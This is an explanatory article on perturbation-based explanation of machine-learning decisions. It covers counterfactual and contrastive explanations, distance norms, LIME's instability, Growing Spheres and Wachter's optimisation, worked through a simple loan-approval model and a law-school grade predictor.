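# Finding the Smallest Change That Alters a Model's Decision: Optimised Perturbations in Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanations

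## Explaining one decision by changing the input

Perturbation-based explanation is a way to find out why a machine-learning model made a decision about one input by changing that input, running the model again and comparing the outputs. The change is called a *perturbation*. It might be a grey patch over part of a photograph, a synonym in place of a word, or a higher income on a loan application. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, count this among the most popular approaches in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models' decisions understandable.

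Explaining a decision by changing the input is appealing partly because nobody has to describe the inside of the model. A modern neural network can contain millions of interacting numbers, and an account of them would mean little to a person whose loan application has failed. A statement about the application itself fits in one sentence. There is also some legal pressure to explain decisions. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) point out in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that the EU AI Act gives people subject to an algorithmic decision a right to an explanation of it.

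### A small model, and how much of it one can see

A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into classes. It takes a list of *features* (numbers or categories that describe the input), computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The scores may be probabilities or numbers on another scale.

Take a lender whose classifier uses two features, income and savings. Both are standardised, so 0 means the average applicant and 1 means one standard deviation above the average. Call them a and b. The lender approves a loan when

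2a + b − 3 ≥ 0.

One applicant has a = 0.5 and b = 1. The score is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the lender refuses. With only two classes, one score can replace two. Zero or more means approval, and anything less means refusal. The rule is short enough to understand without special methods, so a reader can check by hand whatever a method concludes about it.

The *decision boundary* is the set of points where the decision switches. For this lender it is the straight line 2a + b = 3, which runs through (1, 1) and (0.5, 2). The applicant at (0.5, 1) is on the side the lender rejects. A neural network's boundary is usually curved, and it lies in a space with one dimension per feature, which is usually too many to draw.

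The *gradient* lists the score's slope for each feature, which is how fast the score rises as that feature increases and the others stay fixed. Here it is (2, 1), so a unit of income changes the score twice as much as a unit of savings. These slopes are the same for every applicant because the rule is linear. In a neural network, they vary with the input. A decision tree has no useful gradient because its output stays flat and then jumps.

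Outsiders have varying levels of access to a model. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) reviewed 39 papers and sorted the algorithms by whether they need access to the model's complete internals, its gradients, or only its predictions. A researcher with *full access* can read the parameters and, if the model is smooth enough, compute gradients from them. A researcher with *query access* can only submit inputs and read outputs. The difference matters in practice because a model's owner may want explanations from a remote service without exposing the model to it, as Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*.

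Query access may provide the model's score or only its verdict. An applicant who tries an income of 0.6 and sees the score change to −0.8 knows that the change helped, but one who sees only a second refusal can't tell whether the change had any effect.

Ivanovs and colleagues stress that it is infeasible to try every possible perturbation. A 28-by-28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and there are about 10²³⁶ ways to choose which of them to blank out. Allowing different shades of grey would add even more possibilities. Every method therefore has to select which perturbations to try, and the methods differ mostly in how they select them.

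### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

The standard example of a counterfactual explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the bank would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. In the paper's general form, an explanation gives the values of certain variables that led to the model's score, and other values that would have led to a different score with everything else constant. A *counterfactual explanation* is therefore a changed version of the input, ideally as close to the original as possible, that receives a different prediction. Artelt and colleagues still define it in essentially this way in 2026, as the smallest change that alters the output.

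Such a statement describes the model and may not hold for anything else. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. That trust would vanish if the other person had a different star sign, even if astrology is false. Likewise, under the lender's rule, more savings would have led to approval, whether or not savings make people more likely to repay.

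A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this outcome and not that one?" In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed philosophy and psychology and concluded that people nearly always ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice equally well.

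A foil also makes the answer shorter. To explain why a program labelled an image as a spider rather than a beetle, we need only mention the eight legs, since beetles have six. A full account of why it is a spider would also have to cover the eyes, wings and stinger.

Miller distinguishes the two ideas, which are easily confused. The foil is an alternative *outcome*, while a counterfactual, in his usage, is an alternative *cause*. For the refused applicant, the foil is approval and the counterfactual is the same applicant with a higher income. Stepin, Alonso and colleagues (2021) similarly write in *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods* that contrastive explanations justify why the output is not different, while counterfactual ones show how it could be changed.

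*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) notes that many researchers treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as closely related or even interchangeable. It then offers a stricter definition, in which a contrastive explanation is a counterfactual one with no unnecessary parts. Suppose someone tells the applicant that adding 0.5 to income and 1 to savings would have brought approval. This is true, but either change alone would have been enough, so the pair is not a contrastive explanation under the stricter definition.

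In the methods covered here, "contrastive explanation" has a narrower technical sense, which *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) adopted from medicine and criminology. Such an explanation has two parts. The *pertinent positive* is the least that must be present in the input for the model to keep its prediction. The *pertinent negative* is the smallest addition that would change the prediction, so it must be absent for the prediction to hold. In the paper's example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, which would fit either flu or pneumonia, but no sputum or chills. Those absences point to flu.

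A pertinent negative is similar to a counterfactual, except that it may only add to the input, while a counterfactual may add and remove at the same time. Adding and removing only make sense relative to a value that counts as "nothing there", called the feature's *base value*. For a pixel on a black background, this is zero; for an income, it might be the median.

### How to measure a change

Which change is smallest depends on how size is measured, and three measures are in common use. *L0* counts the features that changed. *L1* adds up the absolute sizes of the changes. *L2* is the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here are three changes that each bring the applicant's score to exactly zero, and so to approval.

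| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Savings up 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income up 0.4, savings up 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

The first and second changes are the same size under L0. Under L1, raising income alone is the smallest change. Under L2, the mixture is smallest, because moving both features in proportion to the gradient gives the shortest straight path to the boundary. So even for a model this simple, the "smallest change" depends on the norm chosen before the search.

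*On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) defends L1 as a measure of effort, assuming that the features are independent and that the effort to change each one is proportional to the size of the change. It defends L0 because a person can often work on only a few things at a time, even if doing so takes more effort in total. *NICE* (2021), which presents an algorithm for finding counterfactuals, mentions the criticism that L0 is a very rough measure of distance because a tiny raise and an enormous one both count as one change.

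Some methods measure the size of a change in other ways. *P²CE* (2026) uses the average change across the numerical features, the largest single change, and the number of changes. Several methods use the *elastic net*, a penalty that combines L1 with the square of L2 and favours changes that are few and small.

The size of a change also depends on the units. If income is measured in pounds, any realistic change in it would swamp a change in the number of outstanding loans. Researchers therefore rescale the features, for example by dividing each change by the feature's range or by a measure of its typical spread. The lender could standardise income and savings, but this assumes that one standard deviation of savings is as hard to gain as one of income, which is doubtful for most people. Artelt and colleagues warn that the right way to measure a change depends heavily on the domain, and that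 many toolboxes nonetheless use a generic distance such as L1 or L2.

### Yardsticks for an explanation

The simplest test is *validity*, meaning whether the model gives the changed input the prediction stated in the explanation. Checking this takes one query to the model. For a batch of generated counterfactuals, Verma and colleagues define validity as the share that the model assigns to the desired class.

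A change can be valid and small but still worthless as advice. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of an applicant who gets a loan by declaring two more pets than she owns.

*Sparsity* measures how few features a perturbation changes. It is what researchers call L0 when they use it to judge a result. The usual argument for sparsity is that people find short explanations easier to follow. Researchers have not agreed on how many changes to allow, though Verma and colleagues cite one group that calls a counterfactual sparse only if it changes at most two features.

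*Plausibility* is how closely the changed input resembles real data, above all data of the class it has moved into. The smallest change that alters the decision may produce an input unlike any real applicant, even when a larger change would produce a realistic one. If hardly anyone with a middling income has savings two standard deviations above average, then "savings up 1" is less plausible than "income up 0.5". Measuring plausibility requires a model of the data as well as a model of the decision. In *CEL*, a software library and benchmark for counterfactual methods, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) train a separate model to estimate how probable each changed input is. Other researchers measure the distance to the nearest training examples. These methods can disagree, so a plausibility score is only as reliable as the model of the data used to compute it.

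*Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model responds to. It matters most for methods that use a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one near a single input. Suppose someone imitates the lender with the rule a + b − 2 ≥ 0. This surrogate also refuses the applicant, so it agrees with the lender at that point. But it gives income and savings equal weight, and it implies that an extra 0.5 of savings would be enough for approval. With that change, the lender's real score would be −0.5, another refusal. A valid counterfactual avoids this error because it has been tested on the model itself. However, it is exact about only one point and gives little idea of how the model behaves elsewhere.

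The last measure is the number of *queries* a method makes to the model. Published comparisons more often report running time, as Furman and colleagues do, but running time depends on the machine, and the number of queries matters more to someone who can reach the model only through a remote service. With full access to a neural network, one forward pass and one backward pass give the whole gradient. With only query access, the obvious way to estimate the gradient is to change each feature slightly in turn, which takes one extra query per feature. That is 2 extra queries for the lender and 784 for the handwritten digit, and a search may need a new estimate at every step.

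No method is best on every measure. According to *NICE*, some studies have found an inherent trade-off between sparsity and plausibility. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that there are still no clear guidelines for judging counterfactuals beyond checking validity, and that new methods generally beat older ones on selected measures. A reported improvement may therefore depend on which measures were selected.

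### Two questions about one refusal

The refused applicant could want to know which features matter for applications similar to theirs, or the smallest change to their own application that would lead the lender to approve it.

The first question has more than one correct answer. Income matters twice as much as savings if importance is measured by the gradient. It can also be measured by comparing the applicant with the average one, who scores −3. The applicant's above-average income adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to that score, and above-average savings add 1 × 1 = 1, so the two features matter equally and both count in the applicant's favour. Neither answer gives the applicant a target.

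Fernández-Loría and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, found the same gap using real data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They used SHAP, which divides a model's score among its features, to compute importance weights for loans that their system had denied. The weights showed how much each feature had contributed, but not which features would have to change to alter the decision.

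Answering the second question gives a target, such as an income of 1 instead of 0.5, but leaves out the general picture. Counterfactuals do not identify the main reason for the original decision, which Verma and colleagues list as an open problem. An applicant who plans to reapply needs an answer to the second question, but someone checking a model for bias may well care more about the first.

Between 2014 and 2017 researchers covered up parts of an input one at a time or, as in LIME, changed the input at random and fitted a surrogate model to the results. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues framed the search for the smallest change that alters a decision as an optimisation problem. Pertinent positives and negatives followed in 2018, and a version that only needed to query the model appeared in 2019. From 2019 researchers also began to steer the search with *prototypes*, representative points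 of the class that the input should move into. Others developed exact solvers and evolutionary search over the same period. Since 2021 researchers have built larger benchmarks, tested explanations with people, and worked on minimal edits to text.

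## 2014 to 2017: trying changes at random or one at a time

Advertisers pay to keep their advertisements off web pages with adult content, and a classifier decides which pages those are. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost (2014) explained why a classifier blocked a page by listing words from it. Deleting all the listed words changes the predicted class, but deleting only some of them does not. For one page, deleting "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" lowered the score from 0.89 to −0.01, just below the threshold of zero.

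Such a list describes a counterfactual that may only remove words, with zero occurrences as each word's base value. Martens and Provost (2011) had circulated a working paper on the subject, *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, before the journal article appeared. Ivanovs and colleagues instead date the start of perturbation research to a study in which Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of photographs with grey masks.

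### Deleting words until the class changes

A page with 100 different words has about 75 million sets of five, so Martens and Provost let the model's score guide the search, in an algorithm called SEDC:

1. Delete each word on its own and record the new class and score. Any word that changes the class by itself is an explanation.
2. Among the sets that have not changed the class, take the one that lowered the score most. Form every set that adds one more word to it.
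3. Throw out any set that contains an explanation already found, because its extra words would be superfluous. Query the model on the rest.
4. Return to step 2, for up to 30 rounds.

For a linear model, they proved that no explanation is shorter than the first one found. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, so deleting the words that contribute most brings the score below the threshold with the fewest deletions. For a nonlinear model, a shorter explanation may exist, so they searched for one by replacing groups of words with smaller groups. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations and took up to two hours per explanation.

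Their main test used 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. With lists of up to 30 words, SEDC explained 84% of the test pages for a linear classifier. The shortest list averaged 15.1 words, and finding the first list took about three seconds. For a nonlinear classifier, SEDC explained 82% of the pages and the shortest list averaged 11.1 words, but finding the first list took 169 seconds, mainly because each query to the model took longer. Some pages had no explanation because they contained so much evidence of adult content that deleting 30 words didn't change their classification.

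A single list of the classifier's most important words would have had to include more than 2,000 words to explain even half of the pages.

Martens and Provost gave less attention to why the classifier let a page through. For all 46 adult pages that it wrongly passed, they found words whose deletion would have made it block the page, such as "watch" and "bikini" on one of them. But deleting words cannot show what a page is missing. They wrote that a page often passes because it lacks "any of the countless possible combinations of evidence" that would have led to a block. Pertinent negatives are an attempt to identify the smallest of those combinations.

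### LIME: random changes and a surrogate model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also removed parts of the input, but they did so at random and did not look for a flip. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), fits a surrogate model to the results and reports its weights. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into components that a person can understand, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels called *superpixels*. Write the input as a row of ones, one for each component.
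2. Draw N perturbed samples. For each, choose at random how many components to keep, and which. A zero means that the word is missing or the superpixel is grey.
3. Query the model on every sample.
4. Give each sample a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K non-zero weights to the model's scores.

In symbols, x is the original input, f is the model, and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G. Each sample has two forms, the perturbed input z and its row of ones and zeros z′. LIME looks for

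ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ],

where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

and πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

L is the surrogate's squared error summed over the samples, with the *kernel* πₓ giving more weight to errors near the original. D is a distance and σ is the *kernel width*. A sample at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at 2σ has weight 0.02. The penalty Ω is infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero weights. Solving this exactly is intractable, so LIME first selects K components with the Lasso, a regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

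The user chooses the number of queries, N. With N = 5,000, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took about ten minutes.

LIME's weights can reveal a bad model even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high weight to "Posting", a word from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned to rely on this quirk of the data set.

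*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Kernel SHAP, which runs the same kind of regression as LIME but replaces LIME's hand-picked kernel with one derived from game theory. The resulting regression weights are Shapley values. Each is the average of a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added, and together they sum exactly to the gap between the model's score and a baseline score.

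### What the weights tell the refused applicant

Suppose someone samples incomes and savings around the refused applicant's and fits a linear surrogate to the lender's score. The lender's rule is linear, so the fit is perfect and the weights match the gradient, 2 for income and 1 for savings. Like the gradient, the weights rank the features but don't give the size of the change needed. Because the rule is linear, the applicant could divide the missing point by the income weight of 2 to get the required rise in income, 0.5. With a curved model, the same calculation could easily be wrong, because the surrogate is only an approximation and its samples may lie mostly on one side of the boundary. Later papers on contrastive explanations compared their methods with LIME directly.

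Even the ranking depends on how LIME processes tables of numbers. By default, it splits each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data and records only whether a sample falls into the same bin as the original (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Explaining the Explainer*). It fits weights to these records rather than to the raw values, so a feature's weight measures how much higher the score is, on average, inside the original's bin than outside it.

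In the lender example, if income and savings are independent and normally distributed, the applicant's income of 0.5 is in the third quartile, where the average is 0.32, compared with −0.11 across the other three. Savings of 1 are in the top quartile, where the average is 1.27, compared with −0.42 across the rest. Multiplying these gaps by the lender's weights of 2 and 1 gives about 0.9 for income and about 1.7 for savings. Savings now ranks above income, although the lender's rule is the same.

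Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that when the model is linear, the default version gives each feature a weight proportional to its true coefficient, so a feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero. But the multiplier varies between features, which is how savings overtook income. They also found that for models that divide the input space into boxes, as decision trees do, artefacts can make the explanation misleading.

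### How far the sampling itself shapes the answer

LIME draws new samples each time it runs, so its weights differ somewhat between runs on the same input. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures this variation by ranking the regions of an image in each run and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs.

More samples help. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg showed that the weights settle around fixed values as the number of samples, N, grows. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many queries. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples that guarantees any chosen precision, but that number contains the factor 2^(4d), where d is the number of components, so each extra component multiplies it by at least sixteen. Another factor, e^(4/σ²), becomes very large when the kernel is narrow. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an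 explanation that uses 5,000 samples for fifty superpixels, though fewer samples than it requires may well be enough in practice.

The stability of LIME explanations also depends on the model being explained. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored this stability for four tree-based classifiers on three data sets. The scores ranged from 0.83, for a random forest on the Telco data, to 0.52, for a LightGBM model on data about staff leaving their jobs.

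A separate problem is that two almost identical inputs can get very different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, took an input x and searched its surroundings for the x′ that maximised

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e is the explanation. A high ratio means that a tiny change in the input greatly alters the explanation. LIME was steady on a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points on a small neural network. When they added slight noise to a handwritten digit, the predicted probability barely moved, yet LIME's explanation sometimes changed dramatically. Overall, methods that only query the model were less stable than those that use gradients. Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, list the same ratio as a measure of stability.

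However, the ratio is an imperfect measure of LIME. The numerator includes LIME's run-to-run noise, and dividing by a tiny distance magnifies it. The ratio could also be too low, because LIME was so slow that the search was limited to 40 evaluations, compared with 200 for the faster methods, and may have missed worse cases.

It is also debatable whether an explanation should be steady when the model is not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think it depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging a model wants to see all its erratic responses, while understanding the phenomenon behind the data requires the parts of the explanation that hold across similar inputs.

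The choice of kernel width can distort LIME's weights more than noise does. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight other features that had no effect. They used 10,000 samples per run and weighted them by their actual distance from the original. The standard software instead uses the number of features that changed bins. At a width of 1, the two relevant features received weights of 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second feature's weight was zero.

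The same thing can happen in the lender example. Under their formula, and with the normal distributions assumed above, income has zero weight in the refused applicant's explanation at a width of about 0.69. At narrower widths its weight is negative, as if the applicant's income bracket counted against them. They found no principled way to choose the width.

Checking how well the surrogate fits the model can miss such problems. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how binning a table's features differently affects LIME, using 5,400 explanations of random forests. The surrogate's weights changed, but its R², the share of the variation in the model's scores that it reproduces, stayed almost constant.

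LIME's usual sampling also ignores the dependencies between features, according to *Regional Explanations* (2026). If income and savings tend to rise together, sampling them separately creates high earners with no savings. Such people are rare, but the weights then depend partly on how the model treats them. The same concern applies to photographs with grey holes and sentences with missing words. An adversary can even build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

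### Which repairs work

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which are meant to improve stability. About half of the variants have no public code. Many of the papers compare their variant only with standard LIME, so there is no reliable ranking of the repairs. A few do have specific support:

- **More samples** reduce the variation between runs, as the theory predicts, but they do nothing about a badly chosen width or unrealistic inputs. A variant called S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs.
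- **Real neighbours.** DLIME clusters the training data and uses the original's nearest neighbours there in place of random samples. This removes the sampling noise, but the user needs the training data.
- **Smooth sampling.** *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for a variant called C-LIME, the change in the explanation is at most M/(2σ) times the change in the input. M is the model's steepest slope and σ is the spread of the samples. The bound does not worsen with more features, but it weakens as the neighbourhood shrinks, so a more local explanation has a weaker guarantee.
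- **A curved surrogate.** In *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), a non-linear version called HF-LIME had a lower median error than LIME for three types of classifier on two small data sets. This improves fidelity, though a curved surrogate is harder to read than a short list of weights.

The refused applicant can't learn from any of these variants how much they would need to change. One of the 48, LSLIME, does start by finding the nearest decision boundary, using the search from a method built to find counterfactuals.

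### Growing Spheres: widening the search until the decision flips

That method is Growing Spheres, by Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*. It needs no training data and no scores, only the predicted class. For an input x, it looks for a point e in another class that minimises

c(x, e) = ‖x − e‖₂ + γ‖x − e‖₀,

which is the L2 distance plus a charge of γ for each changed feature. Minimising both terms together is difficult, so the algorithm deals with distance first and sparsity second:

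1. Sample n points at random within distance η of x. If any of them is in another class, halve η and start again, until none is.
2. Sample n points in a shell of thickness η around the ball. If they all keep the original class, move out to the next shell.
3. When a shell contains points in another class, keep the one closest to x.
4. Find the feature that changed least, restore its original value and query the model. If the class is still different, repeat with the next smallest change. Otherwise, put that change back and stop.

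(The published pseudocode skips the shell between η and 2η, presumably by accident.)

In the lender example, the first three steps raise income by about 0.4 and savings by about 0.2, which is close to the shortest route to approval. Step 4 then returns savings, the smaller change, to its original value. The score falls to about −0.2 and the lender refuses again, so the algorithm stops with both changes in place. Raising income alone by 0.5 would have been enough, but step 4 can only undo changes, not enlarge the ones that remain.

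Laugel and colleagues tried the method on a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether an online article would get more than 1,400 shares. One article that the model expected to be unpopular would have been classified as popular if the least-shared article it referred to had received 2,016 more shares and the average for its keywords had been 913 higher. Over 11,893 test articles, no explanation changed more than 17 features, and 80% changed nine or fewer.

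They also used it on a classifier that told handwritten eights from nines. No explanation changed more than 62 of the 784 pixels, and many of the changes opened or closed the lower loop, as one would hope. But the changed images were not proper digits, and a person would probably still have seen one of them as the original nine with some noise. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to describe the classifier, not the reality it approximates, but such implausible changes are a failure for a person who wants advice.

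The search also needs many queries. Both experiments used n = 10,000 and η = 0.001, or ten million queries per unit of distance. The refused applicant is 0.45 from the boundary, so these settings would take about 4.5 million queries for a model with two features. Step 4 adds at most one query per feature.

The search gets harder as the number of features grows, because a random step of length r in d dimensions typically moves only about r/√d towards or away from a flat boundary. With 784 pixels, that is 1/28 of the step's length. The shells therefore grow past the nearest point on the boundary until a sample happens to fall on the other side. For a flat boundary one unit away, a rough calculation with the same settings puts the first flip a little under 2 units out with 58 features, and between 5 and 6 units out with 784. The search needs some 17 million queries in the first case and over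 50 million in the second, where the counterfactual is more than five times as far away as it needs to be. Larger samples would bring it closer, but the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features.

Much of this computation is needed because the search uses only the predicted class. Millions of samples keep the original class, and none of them affects where the search samples next, even when the model can also return a score showing which came closest to changing class.

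## 2017: solving for the closest input with a different outcome

When a model is smooth and a researcher has full access to it, the gradient of the score gives the direction to move the input at every step. Wachter and colleagues used this to replace random search with an optimisation problem. They held the network's weights fixed and adjusted one input until the output matched a target, whereas training holds the inputs fixed and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Any software that can train the network can therefore also find its counterfactuals.

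### The objective

Let x be the original input, x′ a changed version, f(x′) the model's score for it, and y′ the score that the person wants. The closest counterfactual solves

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ].

The first term is the squared gap between the score and the target, and d is the distance from the original. The number λ sets how much a gap costs relative to distance. Taking the maximum over λ makes any gap infinitely expensive, so in principle only inputs that hit the target exactly can win, and the closest of those does. A computer can't use an infinite λ, so in practice the method approaches the target in rounds:

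1. Choose a target score and a modest λ, and start from a random x′.
2. Minimise the objective with ADAM, a standard gradient method that adapts the step size for each feature.
3. If the score is still too far from the target, raise λ and minimise again.
4. Repeat from other random starts and keep the best result.

The search uses random starts because a curved model can have several *local minima*, points where the objective is lower than anywhere nearby but not necessarily the lowest overall. The counterfactuals found at the other minima are also useful. Wachter and colleagues thought that several varied counterfactuals would often help a person more than the single closest one, which might depend on something the person cannot change.

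The refused applicant has a score of −1 and needs 0. The table shows the best changes to income and savings as λ rises, first with the squared L2 distance and then with L1.

| λ | Squared L2: income, savings | Score | L1: income, savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.13, +0.07 | −0.67 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| 1 | +0.33, +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.38, 0 | −0.25 |
| 10 | +0.39, +0.20 | −0.02 | +0.49, 0 | −0.025 |
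| 100 | +0.40, +0.20 | −0.002 | +0.50, 0 | −0.0025 |

As λ rises, the solutions approach the smallest changes already found for this applicant, which are 0.4 more income and 0.2 more savings under L2 (a length of 0.447) and 0.5 more income under L1. Under L1, savings stay the same at every λ because a unit of savings adds as much to the distance as a unit of income but raises the score by only half as much.

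The score in the table never quite reaches zero, so the lender would refuse all of these changed applications. Users of the method therefore have to set the target slightly past the boundary and query the model to check the result. The squared gap also penalises a score above the target as heavily as one below it, even though exceeding the threshold does the applicant no harm.

Gradients greatly reduce the computation needed for the search. Ten random starts, with five values of λ for each start and 1,000 steps per run, would take 50,000 gradient evaluations, while Growing Spheres needed about 4.5 million queries for the same applicant. But the method can't work without gradients, which rules out decision trees.

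Solving for the target also avoids extrapolating from a surrogate model. Wachter and colleagues showed the danger of extrapolation using a wavy score curve for a single feature, looking for a value that would lower the score to −10. A straight line fitted very close to the original point put that value at −2.5, where the true score was 91.5. Two lines fitted over other ranges were flat and never reached −10. Another put the answer near 0.9, a local peak of the curve. The counterfactual was 2.15. They conceded, though, that a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the slope.

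### Choosing the distance

For tables of data, Wachter and colleagues recommended L1 with each change divided by the feature's *median absolute deviation* (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median, over everyone in the data, of the distance between a person's value for feature k and the median value.

Suppose five people have incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £200,000. The median is £30,000, and the distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, £0, £5,000 and £170,000. The median of those distances, the MAD, is £5,000. The standard deviation is about £69,000, almost entirely because of the £200,000 income. A £10,000 raise is therefore two units when measured by MAD, but only about a seventh of a unit when measured by standard deviation. MAD better reflects how large such a raise is for most of these people.

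The scaling can change the explanation. If a few very high earners inflate the standard deviation of income in the lender's data, the MAD of standardised income might be 0.3 while that of savings is 0.7. Raising income by 0.5 then gives a distance of 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67, and raising savings by 1 gives 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. The closest counterfactual becomes "savings up 1", although the income change was closer under plain L1.

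MAD also fails when more than half of the people share the same value for a feature, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. This happens with any yes-or-no feature that doesn't split the data exactly in half, so such features need a different scale.

### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' average first-year grade from their previous grade-point average (GPA), law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. Fairness researchers use this data set because models trained on it tend to be biased against black students. The predicted grades were normalised so that 0 was the average, and for each student Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to change for the prediction to be 0. Students 1 and 2 were above average, so their counterfactuals had to lower the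 prediction.

With plain squared distance, the optimiser treated race as a continuous variable and returned values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0. To prevent this, the researchers solved the problem once with race held at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer answer. The table gives the GPA and LSAT for the resulting counterfactuals, in all of which the student is white.

| Student | Prediction | Original GPA, LSAT | Plain squared distance | Scaled squared distance | L1 divided by MAD |
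|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 0.17 | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2, white | 0.54 | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3, black | −0.77 | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 4, black | −0.83 | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5, white | −0.57 | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Plain squared distance produced impossible GPAs, such as −1.6 and 8.4. It treats a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in exam score, although GPAs span only a few points and exam scores span dozens. Changing the GPA therefore shifted the prediction while adding less distance.

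Scaling by the standard deviation kept every GPA within 0.2 of its original value. (The published formula divides the squared change by the standard deviation rather than its square, so the result still depends somewhat on the units.) L1 divided by MAD did not change any GPA. For the white students, it changed only the exam score, so each explanation could fit in one sentence. For example, student 5 would have had an average prediction with an LSAT of 34.9.

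The score still has to rise by 16.6 points, from 18.3 to 34.9, so the closest input with a different outcome can be far from the original. The distance also ignores whether someone with a GPA of 2.7 is likely to score 34.9.

Wachter and colleagues got similarly short answers from a second network, which estimated the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight measurements. They kept each feature within the range found in the training data and set the target risk at 0.5. One woman would have had a score of 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3, with everything else unchanged. They defended treating the features as independent by arguing that one use of a counterfactual is to find errors in a person's records, where a mistyped insulin level doesn't alter any other entry. This defence holds for checking records but not for medical advice, because insulin in a real body would not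 change on its own.

### What the change of race shows

Both black students became white in their counterfactuals, which is evidence that the network's predictions for them depended on race. If race had made no difference, changing it back would have kept the prediction at 0 and reduced the distance, so the version with the changed race could not have been the closest. This reasoning holds only if the optimiser found the closest point in both runs, which random starts make more likely but don't guarantee.

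Student 3's counterfactual changes race and also adds 5.5 points to the exam score, so it doesn't show how large the effect of race is on its own. A researcher can measure that by changing race alone and querying the network once.

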